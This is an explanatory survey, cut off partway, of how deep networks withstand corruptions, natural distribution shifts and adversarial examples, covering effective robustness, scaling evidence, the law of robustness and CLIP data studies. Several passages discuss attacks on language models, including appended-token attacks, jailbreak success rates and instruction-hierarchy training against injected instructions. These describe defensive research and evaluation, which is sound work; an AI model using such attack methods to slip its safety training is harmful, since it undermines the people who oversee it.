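# Incidental and deliberately trained robustness in deep networks, and how far each generalizes

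## What robustness is and how a network can come to have it

In machine learning, robustness is how well a model maintains its performance when its inputs change in ways that should not change the correct answer. Deep neural networks, the layered models behind current image recognition, chatbots and game-playing programs, vary widely in robustness. A network may handle a certain kind of altered input because its developers included such inputs in training. It may also do so without that preparation, apparently because it is large, learned from very varied data, or is good at the task. The difference matters to anyone who deploys a network, since developers can train only on the difficulties they think of, and the network will encounter others in use.

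### One classifier, three tests

Suppose a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labeled photographs in 1,000 categories, correctly labels a photograph of a tortoise. It may still mislabel the same photograph behind computer-generated fog, a pencil sketch of a tortoise, or the original photograph with its pixels changed by amounts too small to see. A person would answer "tortoise" each time. The classifier's three errors would have different causes.

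A corruption is a degradation of the input with no hostile intent behind it. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a widely used test of robustness to corruptions. It applies 15 types, including noise, blur, snow and fog, to ImageNet's validation photographs at five levels of severity. The fog is generated separately for each image. The score is an average, so a classifier can do well on the test while failing badly on a few images.

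The sketch comes from a different source, rather than from degrading a photograph. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift natural when the test uses only unmodified images, and synthetic when someone modifies existing images to test robustness. The usual test for sketches is ImageNet-Sketch, which matches ImageNet's validation set in categories and size. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* because they worried that classifiers rely on cues that merely accompany an object. Sea turtles tend to appear in photographs of the sea and tortoises in photographs of land, so a classifier can score well by using the background. A black-and-white sketch has little background, color or texture for it to use. AlexNet, an early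 convolutional network, labels about 56 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) lists two AlexNet baselines at 10 and 12 percent on the sketches.

The nudged photograph is an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered after searching for a change that makes the model fail. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found hardly perceptible changes of this kind by maximizing the network's prediction error. They also found that the same change could fool a second network trained on a different part of the data, so the failure is not an accident of one training run. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described the changes as small but intentionally worst-case. The problem remains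 after a decade of work on defenses, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with a panda that a network no longer recognizes after a change invisible to the eye.

All three pictures involve a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model learned from and those it receives in use. Test data are in-distribution when they come from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution when they come from a different one. The distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, while the relation between an input and its correct label, P(Y|X), stays the same. An error is a failure of robustness only if this relation stays the same. If the fog were so thick that no tortoise remained visible, it would no longer be fair to expect the answer "tortoise".

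Passing one of these tests is weak evidence that a network will pass the others. The clearest example is the contrast between random and adversarial noise, since both consist of numbers added to pixel values. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) explains this contrast geometrically. An image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, which the classifier divides into labeled regions separated by borders. In most random directions the nearest border is far away, so changing the label takes a lot of random noise. For virtually any image, though, a border lies very close in some directions, and an attacker searches for those directions.

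### What an attacker may do, and how to count the damage

"Robust to attack" means nothing until someone says which attacks. A threat model does this: it states which changes an attacker may make and how large they may be. For images, the usual threat model lets the attacker add to the image x any perturbation δ whose size is at most ε:

‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The double bars denote a norm, a measure of size, and the permitted perturbations form a ball of radius ε around the image. Under the ℓ∞ norm, size means the largest change to any single pixel value. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defenses, sets ε to 8/255 for the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, so an attacker may change each value by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. For ImageNet it uses 4/255. Under the ℓ2 norm, size means the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker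 can concentrate most of the change in a few pixels. Researchers choose these radii so that no permitted change should alter the image's true label.

Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted δ. Nobody can compute this exactly for networks of realistic size, so evaluators run an attack and measure the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly. This gives an upper bound, because a stronger attack may cause more errors. Croce and colleagues stress that a poorly chosen attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Corruption tests don't have this problem, because they don't search for a δ that fools the classifier.

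Text needs a different threat model. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) let attackers append a fixed number of tokens (the word fragments that language models read) to a prompt, 10 or 25 depending on the attack. They report the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs handled correctly before the attack that the model handles wrongly after it. This measure excludes inputs the model already got wrong, so those errors don't count as attack successes. Suppose a spam filter judges 900 of 1,000 emails correctly and an attack flips 90 of those. The attack success rate is 10 percent. Counting every error after the attack would give 19 percent, if the 100 original errors remain.

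Robustness figures are less reliable for chatbots because someone has to judge whether a reply counts as harmful and decide how many tries the attacker gets. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that for these reasons, published work often compares attack success rates that measure different things. An attack that works one time in a hundred has a success rate of 1 percent on a single try, but an attacker with 100 independent tries against the same model succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Two rates are comparable only if they use the same threat model, standard of success and way of combining tries, and if the judges apply that standard accurately.

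### Incidental and trained robustness

Trained robustness is robustness that developers produce by building a chosen kind of change into the training data or objective. The best-known method is adversarial training, which generates new attacks against the current model throughout training. Incidental robustness is robustness to a kind of change that nobody targeted, gained as a side effect of scale, architecture, broad data or skill.

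Robustness to a kind of change is trained if it would disappear if the developer had never aimed at that change, and incidental if it would be there anyway. The labels apply to a model and a kind of change together, so one network can have trained robustness to noise and incidental robustness to fog. Taori and colleagues made a similar distinction when they sorted image classifiers into 78 standard models, 86 with an explicit robustness intervention and 30 that had learned from substantially more data. Sorting whole models works for a survey but is too coarse for cases like the following.

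*Generic data augmentation.* Developers routinely crop and mirror training photographs to get more training examples from them. The resulting robustness to mirrored images is therefore trained, while any robustness to fog in the same network is incidental, because the developers weren't trying to prepare it for fog. Robustness to noise is harder to classify. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions in their ImageNet-C test, which include Gaussian noise, but allow training on other distortions, such as uniform noise. If a developer trains a network on uniform noise and it then does well on Gaussian noise, its robustness is better classed as trained, because the developer was aiming at noise, even though the rules allow this. A good ImageNet-C score achieved within the rules is thus not automatically evidence of incidental robustness.

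Suppose a developer collects hundreds of millions of web images for their variety, and the resulting network copes well with blur. This robustness is incidental because the developer never aimed at blur, but it may not involve any generalization to the unfamiliar, since the training images may include blurred photographs. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched the web collection LAION-400M for the kinds of corruption in ImageNet-C and easily found similar pictures. They also measured the distance between datasets in an image model's feature space. It was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C, and about 70 between LAION and their own set of deliberately bizarre distortions. When training data contains examples of the kind a test treats as unfamiliar, the problem is called domain contamination. A network can have incidental robustness without out-of-distribution robustness,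 or the reverse, because the first depends on what the developer intended and the second on what the training data contained.

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize the application developer's instructions over the user's, and the user's over text from web pages and other tools. They included several kinds of hostile instructions in the training data but deliberately left out jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to escape a model's safety training. The model's robustness to jailbreaks still rose by over 30 percent.

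That gain is trained rather than incidental robustness, even though the hierarchy data contained no jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues list jailbreaks among the attacks that the hierarchy should counter, and they left them out of the data to test whether the training would generalize to them. Jailbreaks were thus a held-out perturbation, a kind of change that developers keep out of training and use only for testing. A comparison model that had similar fine-tuning without the hierarchy examples lacked the gain.

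In a more recent experiment with the same structure, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (*IH-Challenge*, 2026) trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between instructions of different rank, while an attacker model kept revising its prompts against it. Average robustness over 16 benchmarks, some close to the training tasks and some not, rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8 to 88.2 percent. The transfer was uneven, and the score stayed at 86 percent on one unfamiliar test of conflicts between system and developer messages.

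Few cases are this well documented. Outsiders rarely know what a company put into its training data or why, and they can seldom train a second model without the data in question. The counterfactual defines the terms, but applying it usually requires indirect evidence.

### Effective robustness

Better models tend to do better at everything, so a new network that labels more foggy photographs correctly than an old one may be more robust, or it may just be a better classifier that would have gained as much on clear photographs. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model scores 80 percent on the ordinary test and 75 percent on the shifted one, while another scores 90 and 76. The second model is more accurate on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops 14 points between the tests, compared with 5 for the first.

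Their remedy is effective robustness: accuracy under a shift beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts. To compute it, an evaluator takes a set of baseline models with no robustness intervention, measures the ordinary and the shifted accuracy of each, and fits a line through the results. The line fits much better after a change of scale. Accuracy cannot go below 0 or above 1, so the evaluator replaces each accuracy x with its logit, ln(x/(1−x)), which runs from minus to plus infinity. With slope w and intercept b, the prediction is

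β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

where expit is the inverse of logit and turns the result back into an accuracy. The effective robustness of a model f is what remains after subtraction:

ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(ordinary accuracy of f)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the baseline models give w = 1 and b = −0.69. Subtracting 0.69 on the logit scale halves the odds of a correct answer. Model A has an ordinary accuracy of 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1. The line predicts odds of 2 to 1 under the shift, or 66.7 percent. Model A scores 72 percent, so ρ = +5.3 points. Model B has an ordinary accuracy of 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1. The line predicts 4.5 to 1, or 81.8 percent, and Model B scores 80 percent, so ρ = −1.8 points. Model B is still the better choice for a foggy road, with 80 percent against 72, but only Model A does better under the shift than its ordinary accuracy predicts.

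An intervention can give a network a positive ρ while lowering its accuracy on shifted photographs. Suppose the developer of model A started from a network that scored 88 percent on ordinary photographs and 78.6 percent on shifted ones, exactly on the line. The intervention raised ρ from 0 to 5.3 but lowered shifted accuracy by 6.6 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the shifted accuracy after an intervention minus the shifted accuracy before it, which here is −6.6 points. They found the same pattern in real networks. On a test of small changes between neighboring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but average relative robustness, computed for one standard architecture, was −8.5 points.

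All of this depends on ordinary and shifted accuracy falling close to a line, which they often do. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated 790 CIFAR-10 models on foggy images and found that ordinary accuracy accounted for 99 percent of the variance in shifted accuracy (on the probit scale, which is similar to the logit). For some shifts, though, the relation is weak. On tissue slides from a hospital absent from training, models with the same 95 percent ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50 percent, which is chance, to 95 percent, so a ρ computed there would mostly measure scatter.

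The choice of ordinary test also matters when models have different training data. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared networks trained on ImageNet with networks trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the ordinary test, but the ImageNet models mostly did when the test came from YFCC. A model scores low on an ordinary test that does not match its training data, so the line predicts low accuracy under the shift and ρ is misleadingly high. Shi and colleagues replaced the line with a plane, which predicts accuracy under the shift from two ordinary accuracies, one for each training source. In one of their comparisons, between ImageNet and CIFAR-10 models, this cut the apparent advantage of the ImageNet models from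 3.9 points to 0.6. The correction matters for CLIP, a family of models trained on captioned web images, because its high effective robustness depends largely on using ImageNet as the only ordinary test.

Effective robustness also does not show where a gain came from. A model can rise above the line because its developer trained on the shift, because its web data contained the shift, or because it learned something more general, and ρ is the same in each case. A larger network that moves up along the line makes fewer mistakes in fog, but its ρ stays at zero. People who disagree about whether scale makes models robust disagree partly about whether to count that improvement as robustness.

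### Four views

Researchers have given four broad answers to where robustness comes from.

- Robustness comes with scale and skill: as networks grow, pretrain on more data and become better at their tasks, they also come to withstand changes that nobody prepared them for.
- Robustness comes from what the training data covers: a network withstands a shift to the extent that its data already contained something like it, whatever the network's size.
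- Robustness has to be trained: above all against an attacker who searches for failures, a network holds up only if its developers trained it for that purpose.
- Trained robustness stays close to what was trained: deliberate training protects against the chosen changes and their near relatives, and much less against anything else.

Someone can hold more than one of these four views. The last two are compatible, and anyone who holds both should expect developers to keep encountering attacks they did not prepare for. The first two conflict more, because large models are usually also trained on broad data, so a good score on a shifted test can support either view.

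## The view that robustness comes with scale and skill

On this view, developers who make a network larger or better at its task also make it more robust, whether or not they meant to. The evidence began with image classifiers around 2020 and now extends to language models. A theorem supports the view too, although it concerns a different kind of robustness than most of the experiments test.

### Accuracy on the line

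The close relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy that Miller and colleagues found for foggy images also holds for many other shifts. In one test, the researchers trained classifiers on satellite photographs from 2002 to 2013, then measured their accuracy on photographs from 2016 to 2018 in the world region where each did worst. Across 162 models, ordinary accuracy accounted for 98 percent of the variance in shifted accuracy. On a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test, convolutional networks and much older methods, such as nearest-neighbor classifiers, fell on the same line relating ordinary to shifted accuracy. Changing a model's size, training time or number of training images moved it along the line but not off it. For shifts like these, improving ordinary accuracy also improves shifted accuracy at a predictable rate, without any work on robustness.

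Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why a line appears. Inputs have d dimensions and belong to one of two classes, y = +1 or y = −1. Each class scatters evenly around its own mean, yμ, with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with a weight vector θ of length 1 then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The shift multiplies the mean by α and the spread by γ, and it also pushes the mean a distance β in some direction Δ. Putting the new mean and spread into the same formula gives

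Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ)

Without the θ·Δ term, this is a straight line with slope α/γ. If Δ is a random direction, θ·Δ is typically about 1/√d. That is about 0.003 in the researchers' 100,000-dimensional simulation, so every classifier lies close to the line. But an attacker who knows θ can choose Δ = −θ, which makes θ·Δ equal to −1 and the departure from the line about 300 times as large.

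Ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under a shift that has nothing to do with the network's weights, such as fog or satellite images from a new season, but it need not predict accuracy under a shift that someone chose by studying the network. This is probably the most important qualification to the view. Miller and colleagues make the same point about their model, and note that classifiers with similar ordinary accuracy can differ widely under attack, depending on how developers trained them.

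The model also explains an exception among the non-hostile shifts. Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently, while neighboring pixels in real images tend to vary together. With independent noise on CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy accounted for only 44 percent of the variance in shifted accuracy. When the researchers gave the noise the same covariance between pixels as the images, the figure rose to 93 percent.

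### Larger networks, more data and CLIP

A linear trend between accuracy and robustness does not show what causes them to improve. In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) varied the likely causes separately. They pretrained two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and the much larger ResNet-101x3, on between 1 million and 13 million labeled images. They then fine-tuned both on ImageNet and tested them on a range of shifts, including corruptions, video frames and household objects in unusual poses.

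Training the larger network on 13 million images instead of 1 million, with ten times as many training steps, cut its error rate under most shifts by 20 to 30 percent. Replacing the smaller network with the larger one cut the error rate by 5 to 20 percent. These are relative reductions, so a 20 percent cut takes an error rate of 50 percent down to 40. With fewer than the full 13 million images, the longest training runs gave lower accuracy than runs less than half as long, probably because the network overfitted.

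Djolonga and colleagues call the benefit disproportionate because scale raised accuracy on ImageNet itself only marginally. Some of this disproportion follows from the shape of the line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy under the shift. In the previous section's invented example, raising ordinary accuracy by 10 points, from 80 to 90 percent, raises predicted accuracy under the shift by about 15 points, from 66.7 to 81.8 percent, with no effective robustness.

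To see what the larger networks had learned, the same researchers pasted 614 cut-out objects onto 867 backgrounds and varied each object's position, size and rotation. As pretraining data grew, accuracy depended less on all three, especially in the larger network. Accuracy improved most for small objects and those near the edge of the picture. The networks had therefore gained incidental robustness to all three changes. One possible explanation is that larger collections simply contain more photographs of small or off-center objects.

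The most famous result supporting this view came in 2021 from CLIP, a family of models trained on captioned web images. CLIP can classify a photograph "zero-shot", without training on ImageNet's labeled photographs, by comparing it with a written description of each category. Its developers tested it on seven natural shifts, including sketches, artistic renditions and video frames. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet made five times as many mistakes on these shifts as on ImageNet's own test. Zero-shot CLIP models shrank the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy by up to 75 percent. They lay well above the line for ImageNet models, whereas the networks that Miller and colleagues studied had mostly moved along it.

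The developers then fitted a new final classifier to CLIP's features, using ImageNet's training photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4 percent, but average accuracy under the seven shifts fell slightly. It fell by 4.7 points on artistic renditions and by 2.8 on sketches. This counts against the view that skill brings robustness, because the model became much better at the ordinary test and no better under shift. CLIP also read only 88 percent of the handwritten digits in MNIST correctly, fewer than a simple logistic regression on raw pixels. Its developers found almost no images similar to these digits in its training data, which suggests that its successes depend heavily on what that data contained. Shi and colleagues showed that part of CLIP's advantage also depends on using ImageNet as the only ordinary test.

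### Thirty-six vision models

More recently, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 image classifiers whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They used six types of attack: random color changes, two families of partly transparent geometric masks, objects cut out and placed on artificial backgrounds, the ImageNet-C corruptions, and artistic renditions. They call these black-box attacks because the attacker needs no access to the model. But none involves searching for a change that fools a particular network, so the study measures robustness to corruptions and unfamiliar images rather than to adversarial examples in the usual sense.

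Averaged over the six types, the attack success rate in percent followed two fitted lines:

attack success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images)

attack success rate = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(number of parameters)

The paper's summary gives the effect of a tenfold increase as 3.2% for data and 13.4% for model size. The equations show that these figures are percentage points, not relative reductions. Going from 100 million to 1 billion parameters lowers the fitted rate from 34.1% to 20.7%, a relative reduction of 39%. Going from 10 million to 100 million images lowers it from 33.4% to 30.3%, a relative reduction of about 9%.

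A developer also cannot add the two effects together, because larger models usually learn from more data. Among these 36 models, the correlation between size and amount of data was 0.59. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both at once, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of 12.53 points, and a tenfold increase in data with only 0.46. The fit therefore attributed almost all of the apparent benefit of data to size. The models also differ in architecture, data quality and training method, so the fit cannot show that size itself is the cause.

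The best evidence that robustness comes with size is a comparison of four networks from the DINOv2 family. All four learned without labels from the same curated collection of 142 million images, but the largest has fifty times as many parameters as the smallest. The table gives attack success rates under circular masks for these four networks and two others, averaged over four levels of opacity.

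| Network | Parameters (millions) | Training images (millions) | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Attack success rate, circular masks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 23 | 142 | 80.9 | 60.2 |
| DINOv2-B | 87 | 142 | 84.4 | 41.9 |
| DINOv2-L | 306 | 142 | 86.2 | 21.2 |
| DINOv2-G | 1,140 | 142 | 86.7 | 13.4 |
| SwinV2-L | 198 | 14 | 87.2 | 9.5 |
| PaliGemma | 2,920 | 22,256 | 83.7 | 66.7 |

Ordinary accuracy rose by less than 6 points from the smallest DINOv2 network to the largest, while the masks' success rate fell by 47 points. The success rate excludes photographs that a network already got wrong without a mask, so higher accuracy does not automatically lower it. But SwinV2-L resisted the masks better than DINOv2-G, the largest DINOv2, with a sixth of the parameters and a tenth of the training images, and PaliGemma, the largest model in the study, did worse than the smallest DINOv2. The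 PaliGemma comparison is not quite fair, since the researchers trained only a single classification layer on top of its frozen features, but the largest model was still a poor choice for robustness to masks.

The same study also tested deliberate training. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned copies of ResNet-50, a network with 26 million parameters, on ImageNet photographs, half of which carried masks. They call this adversarial fine-tuning, although the masks were either fixed patterns or drawn at random from a set, and were not regenerated against the model as it learned. On an easier ten-category task with a heavy mask of an unfamiliar shape, the original ResNet-50 scored 26 percent and a fine-tuned copy scored 87 percent. DINOv2-B, which has more than three times the parameters and was not fine-tuned on the masks, also scored 87 percent. Six human participants averaged 93 percent.

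So three passes over the modified data gave a small network the robustness that a larger one had without this training. The trained robustness carried over to masks with different numbers of sides, different spacing and a 45-degree rotation, but much less well to new colors. All the fine-tuned copies did worse on a color scheme missing from their training, and the copy trained on only one scheme declined most. The copy trained on random masks in two schemes did best when both shape and color were new, which suggests that more varied training masks help robustness generalize further.

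### Robustness as a by-product of task performance

For language models, the boldest version of the view attributes robustness more to skill than to size. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that once a model masters a task, it also becomes robust to changes in how the task is posed. They tested nine models with downloadable weights on six datasets. The easiest was IMDB, where the model judges whether a film review is positive, and the hardest was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

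The researchers drew 100 questions from each dataset and posed each question in 24 configurations. These combined two paraphrases of the prompt, two numbers of worked examples, three noise settings and two temperatures (which control how randomly a model picks its words). The noise settings were no noise, odd characters in place of spaces, and random strings around the prompt. The nine models produced 129,600 answers. A model counted as robust on a question only if all 24 of its answers agreed, whether they were right or wrong.

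Across the 54 model-dataset pairs, accuracy explained 92.4 percent of the variance in this consistency. The fitted slope was 1.05, so a pair with 10 points more accuracy had on average 10.5 points more consistency. On a separate benchmark of reasoning about tables, which has its own measure of robustness, accuracy and robustness had a dataset-level correlation of 0.91. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that robustness may deserve less attention as a separate goal, and that models are already dependable on tasks they have mastered.

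An obvious worry is that accurate models agree with themselves simply because they are nearly always right. To address it, the researchers computed a chance baseline. If a model answers each version of a question correctly with probability 0.95, and the 24 answers are independent, it gets all of them right with probability

0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.29

On IMDB, the nine models were 95 to 97 percent accurate. The published baseline for consistency runs from 33 to 54 percent, which is what accuracies of 95.5 and 97.5 percent would give, but the actual consistency was 81 to 94 percent. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the average gap between consistency and baseline was even larger, about 63 points.

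This baseline is too easy to beat because it assumes that a model is equally likely to fail on every question, whereas real errors cluster on hard questions. A model that always judged 90 of 100 reviews correctly and guessed at random between two answers each time it saw the other 10 would have an accuracy of 95 percent. Its 24 guesses on a hard review would almost never all agree, so its consistency would be 90 percent, three times the baseline. A model whose answers on those 10 reviews depended entirely on the wording could get the same two scores. Beating the baseline therefore shows that some questions are harder than others, but not how much the wording matters. It would be better to pose one version of each question 24 times and measure how much further consistency falls when the wording changes too.

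The 92.4 percent needs similar care. Average accuracy ranged from 97 percent on IMDB to 45 percent on GPQA, so much of the correlation probably reflects the difference between easy and hard datasets. It is weaker evidence that a better model is more robust on the same dataset. On BoolQ, OpenAI's two gpt-oss models were both about 94 percent accurate, within about a point of each other, but the model with 120 billion parameters gave the same answer every time on 78 of 100 questions, and the one with 20 billion did so on only 56. That is hard to reconcile with the advice to treat strong performance as a sign of reliability. It also suggests that a larger model can be more robust than a smaller one of similar accuracy, although this is not always so. On a set of financial questions, versions of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters had nearly equal accuracy and the same robustness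 score.

A consistency score that counts agreement regardless of correctness is not, by itself, evidence that a model works. On those financial questions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was the least accurate of 14 models, answering 4 percent correctly, but it had the highest robustness score, 63 percent. The benchmark's measure rewards a score that stays the same across versions, even if that score is zero. In an additional analysis of their own six datasets, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues separate consistent success from consistent failure, and the successes alone show much the same pattern. The correlation is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of repeated wrong answers.

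The changes were also mild. Wording, noise, temperature and the number of examples each accounted for at most about half a percent of the variance in whether an answer was correct. The researchers did not test strong adversarial attacks and state that their conclusions may not extend to them. They also left out closed models because of cost. Their results make it plausible that a skilled model will cope with a clumsy or unusual prompt, but not that it will withstand one optimized against it.

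### Why a smooth fit needs many parameters

A theoretical argument for scale does concern small worst-case changes. It uses the Lipschitz constant of a function f, which is the smallest number L such that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs. In other words, L is the steepest rate at which the output can change. If a classifier answers "tortoise" whenever f is positive, and f(x) = 1 for some photograph, then no change of length less than 1/L can alter the answer. A smooth function, meaning one with a small L, thus comes with a guarantee against small adversarial changes.

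In 2021 Bubeck and Sellke proved what they call the universal law of robustness, which *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates in compact form. Take n training examples in d dimensions, with labels that are partly random. A network with p parameters that fits these labels more closely than the noise level must satisfy

L ≳ ε · √(nd/p)

where ε is the margin by which its training error falls below the noise level, and the sign ≳ hides constants and logarithms. Fitting the examples in any way at all takes on the order of n parameters. Fitting them with an L that stays bounded as n and d grow takes on the order of nd. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, each with 3,072 pixel values, nd is about 154 million. That figure is only a rough guide, since the law leaves out constants and real images vary in far fewer dimensions than they have pixel values.

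The proof compares the probability that one smooth function fits the noise with the number of functions a network can express. The theorem assumes isoperimetry, a property of high-dimensional distributions such as the Gaussian. Under this assumption, if a function with Lipschitz constant L is fixed before the data are drawn, its values on random inputs stay within about L/√d of their average, so it is almost constant across nearly all the data. To fit the noise, its small fluctuations would have to line up with the random parts of n labels, which happens with probability at most about exp(−ndε²/L²). A network with p parameters can express roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions, again ignoring logarithms. One of them is likely to fit the noise only if p is at least about ndε²/L², and solving for L gives the law.

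Later work has tested how much the result depends on its assumptions. Wu, Huang and Zhang, in *A Law of Robustness Beyond Isoperimetry* (2023), proved a bound for arbitrary data in a bounded space, but it is only of order √(n/p), without the factor d, so it no longer implies that a smooth fit needs d times as many parameters. According to the short survey in *Does Order Matter* (2026), others replaced squared error with a family of losses that includes common classification losses. *Four Extensions* covers data from a mixture of sources, networks with several outputs, and training examples that depend on one another.

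Counting the functions a network can express works only if its weights are bounded, and Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate their law. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, showed that the law holds for two-layer networks with the common ReLU activation, whatever the size of their weights. The graph of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks. Two kinks in different places cannot cancel each other out, and the slope of a function with Lipschitz constant L can jump by at most 2L at any kink, so smoothness alone limits the effective weights. A network with m neurons that fits n noisy labels must have L at least of order √(n/m), up to a logarithmic factor, so a smooth fit needs roughly one neuron per training example.

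This supports the view that robustness comes with scale less than the name "law of robustness" suggests. The law's bound applies only to networks that fit the noise in their training labels. Smoothness also helps little with larger changes to an image. A pencil sketch of a tortoise is so far from a photograph of one, measured in pixels, that even a smooth classifier may label the two differently, so the law cannot explain why larger networks recognize more sketches.

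Even for small adversarial changes, the law makes size necessary but not sufficient for a smooth fit, because it gives only a lower bound on L. When p is much smaller than nd, every network that fits the noisy labels must be steep somewhere. When p reaches nd, the bound falls to about ε and no longer rules out a smooth fit, but L can still be a thousand or a million. A larger network can express more smooth functions and more jagged ones, and many of both will fit the same training data. Which one the developer gets depends on the training procedure, and the theorem places no condition on that.

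## The view that it comes from what the training data covers

A network may recognize sketches because it has learned what objects look like in any style, or because its training data contained millions of sketches. To tell which, researchers have to change the training data and retrain the network. Several groups have done this for CLIP, each removing more of the test conditions from the data than the last.

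### Tracing CLIP's robustness to its images

CLIP differed from earlier ImageNet classifiers in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues considered five possible causes of CLIP's effective robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, the captions it learned from, the written prompts it uses at test time, and its contrastive loss, which rewards the network for matching each image with its own caption rather than another image's.

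To test whether captions explain CLIP's robustness, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. On the same photographs, they trained one network to match images with captions, as CLIP does, and another to predict category labels. Both kinds of network fell on roughly the same line relating accuracy on ordinary images to accuracy under distribution shift, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from CLIP's trained text encoder raised accuracy but added no effective robustness.

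They also ran the experiment in reverse, using 15 million captioned Flickr images from YFCC, data that does make CLIP robust. They first trained a network on the images alone, then taught it ImageNet's categories using only the 11 percent of images whose captions named exactly one category. This network scored 35.7 percent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 percent under distribution shift. CLIP trained on the full captions scored 37.9 and 19.9 percent, and the two had similar effective robustness.

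The other candidates also failed to explain the robustness. In more than a hundred experiments with different prompts, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell substantially. Networks trained on ImageNet with other contrastive losses had little or no effective robustness. The number of images was not the cause either, since training on more images moves a network along the line but not off it. The remaining candidate was the distribution of the images. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, later measured the same contrast in another way. CLIP models trained on the captioned ImageNet photographs typically lost more than half of their ImageNet accuracy on shifted tests, while those trained on web collections kept much more.

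Fang and colleagues describe the web data as more diverse, and diversity could help in two ways. It might teach a network features that also work on unfamiliar images, or it might simply mean that the training data includes the kinds of image in the tests. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, found some evidence for the second explanation when they trained CLIP on six web sources separately. No source was best on every test. Images from Shutterstock, a stock-picture agency, gave the best results on sketches, while Reddit images gave the highest effective robustness on household objects in unusual poses.

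A network trained on 7.5 million images from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION had an effective robustness between those of networks trained on 15 million images from either source alone. A network trained on all 30 million images also fell in between, even though it saw as many LAION images as the network trained only on LAION. Only LAION's share of the data had fallen. If variety by itself made networks robust, the mixtures should have done at least as well as the better source.

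### Removing the images most like the test

If CLIP does well on sketches because it was trained on those sketches or very similar images, removing those images from the training data should eliminate its advantage. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They used a version of LAION-400M that they had first cut to about 200 million images by removing duplicates and very similar pictures.

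They used an existing CLIP model to turn each image into a vector, and measured the similarity of two images by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The cosine is 1 for identical images and lower for less similar ones. By this measure, 3.1 percent of the test sketches had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04 percent had them in ImageNet's training set. CLIP was also more accurate on sketches that had closer matches in LAION. It correctly labeled 35 percent of the sketches whose nearest LAION image was quite different (a similarity of 0.38), and up to 69 percent of those with a near-copy.

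A correlation like this could arise because common, easy objects have more lookalikes online, so the researchers intervened. For each test sketch t, they found the most similar photograph in ImageNet's training set and noted its similarity, s(t). Then they deleted every LAION image x for which

similarity(t, x) > s(t)

for any test sketch t. They also added ImageNet's own training photographs to the data, so the resulting collection was exactly as far from each test sketch as ImageNet is. This removed 8.3 million images, about 4 percent of the total.

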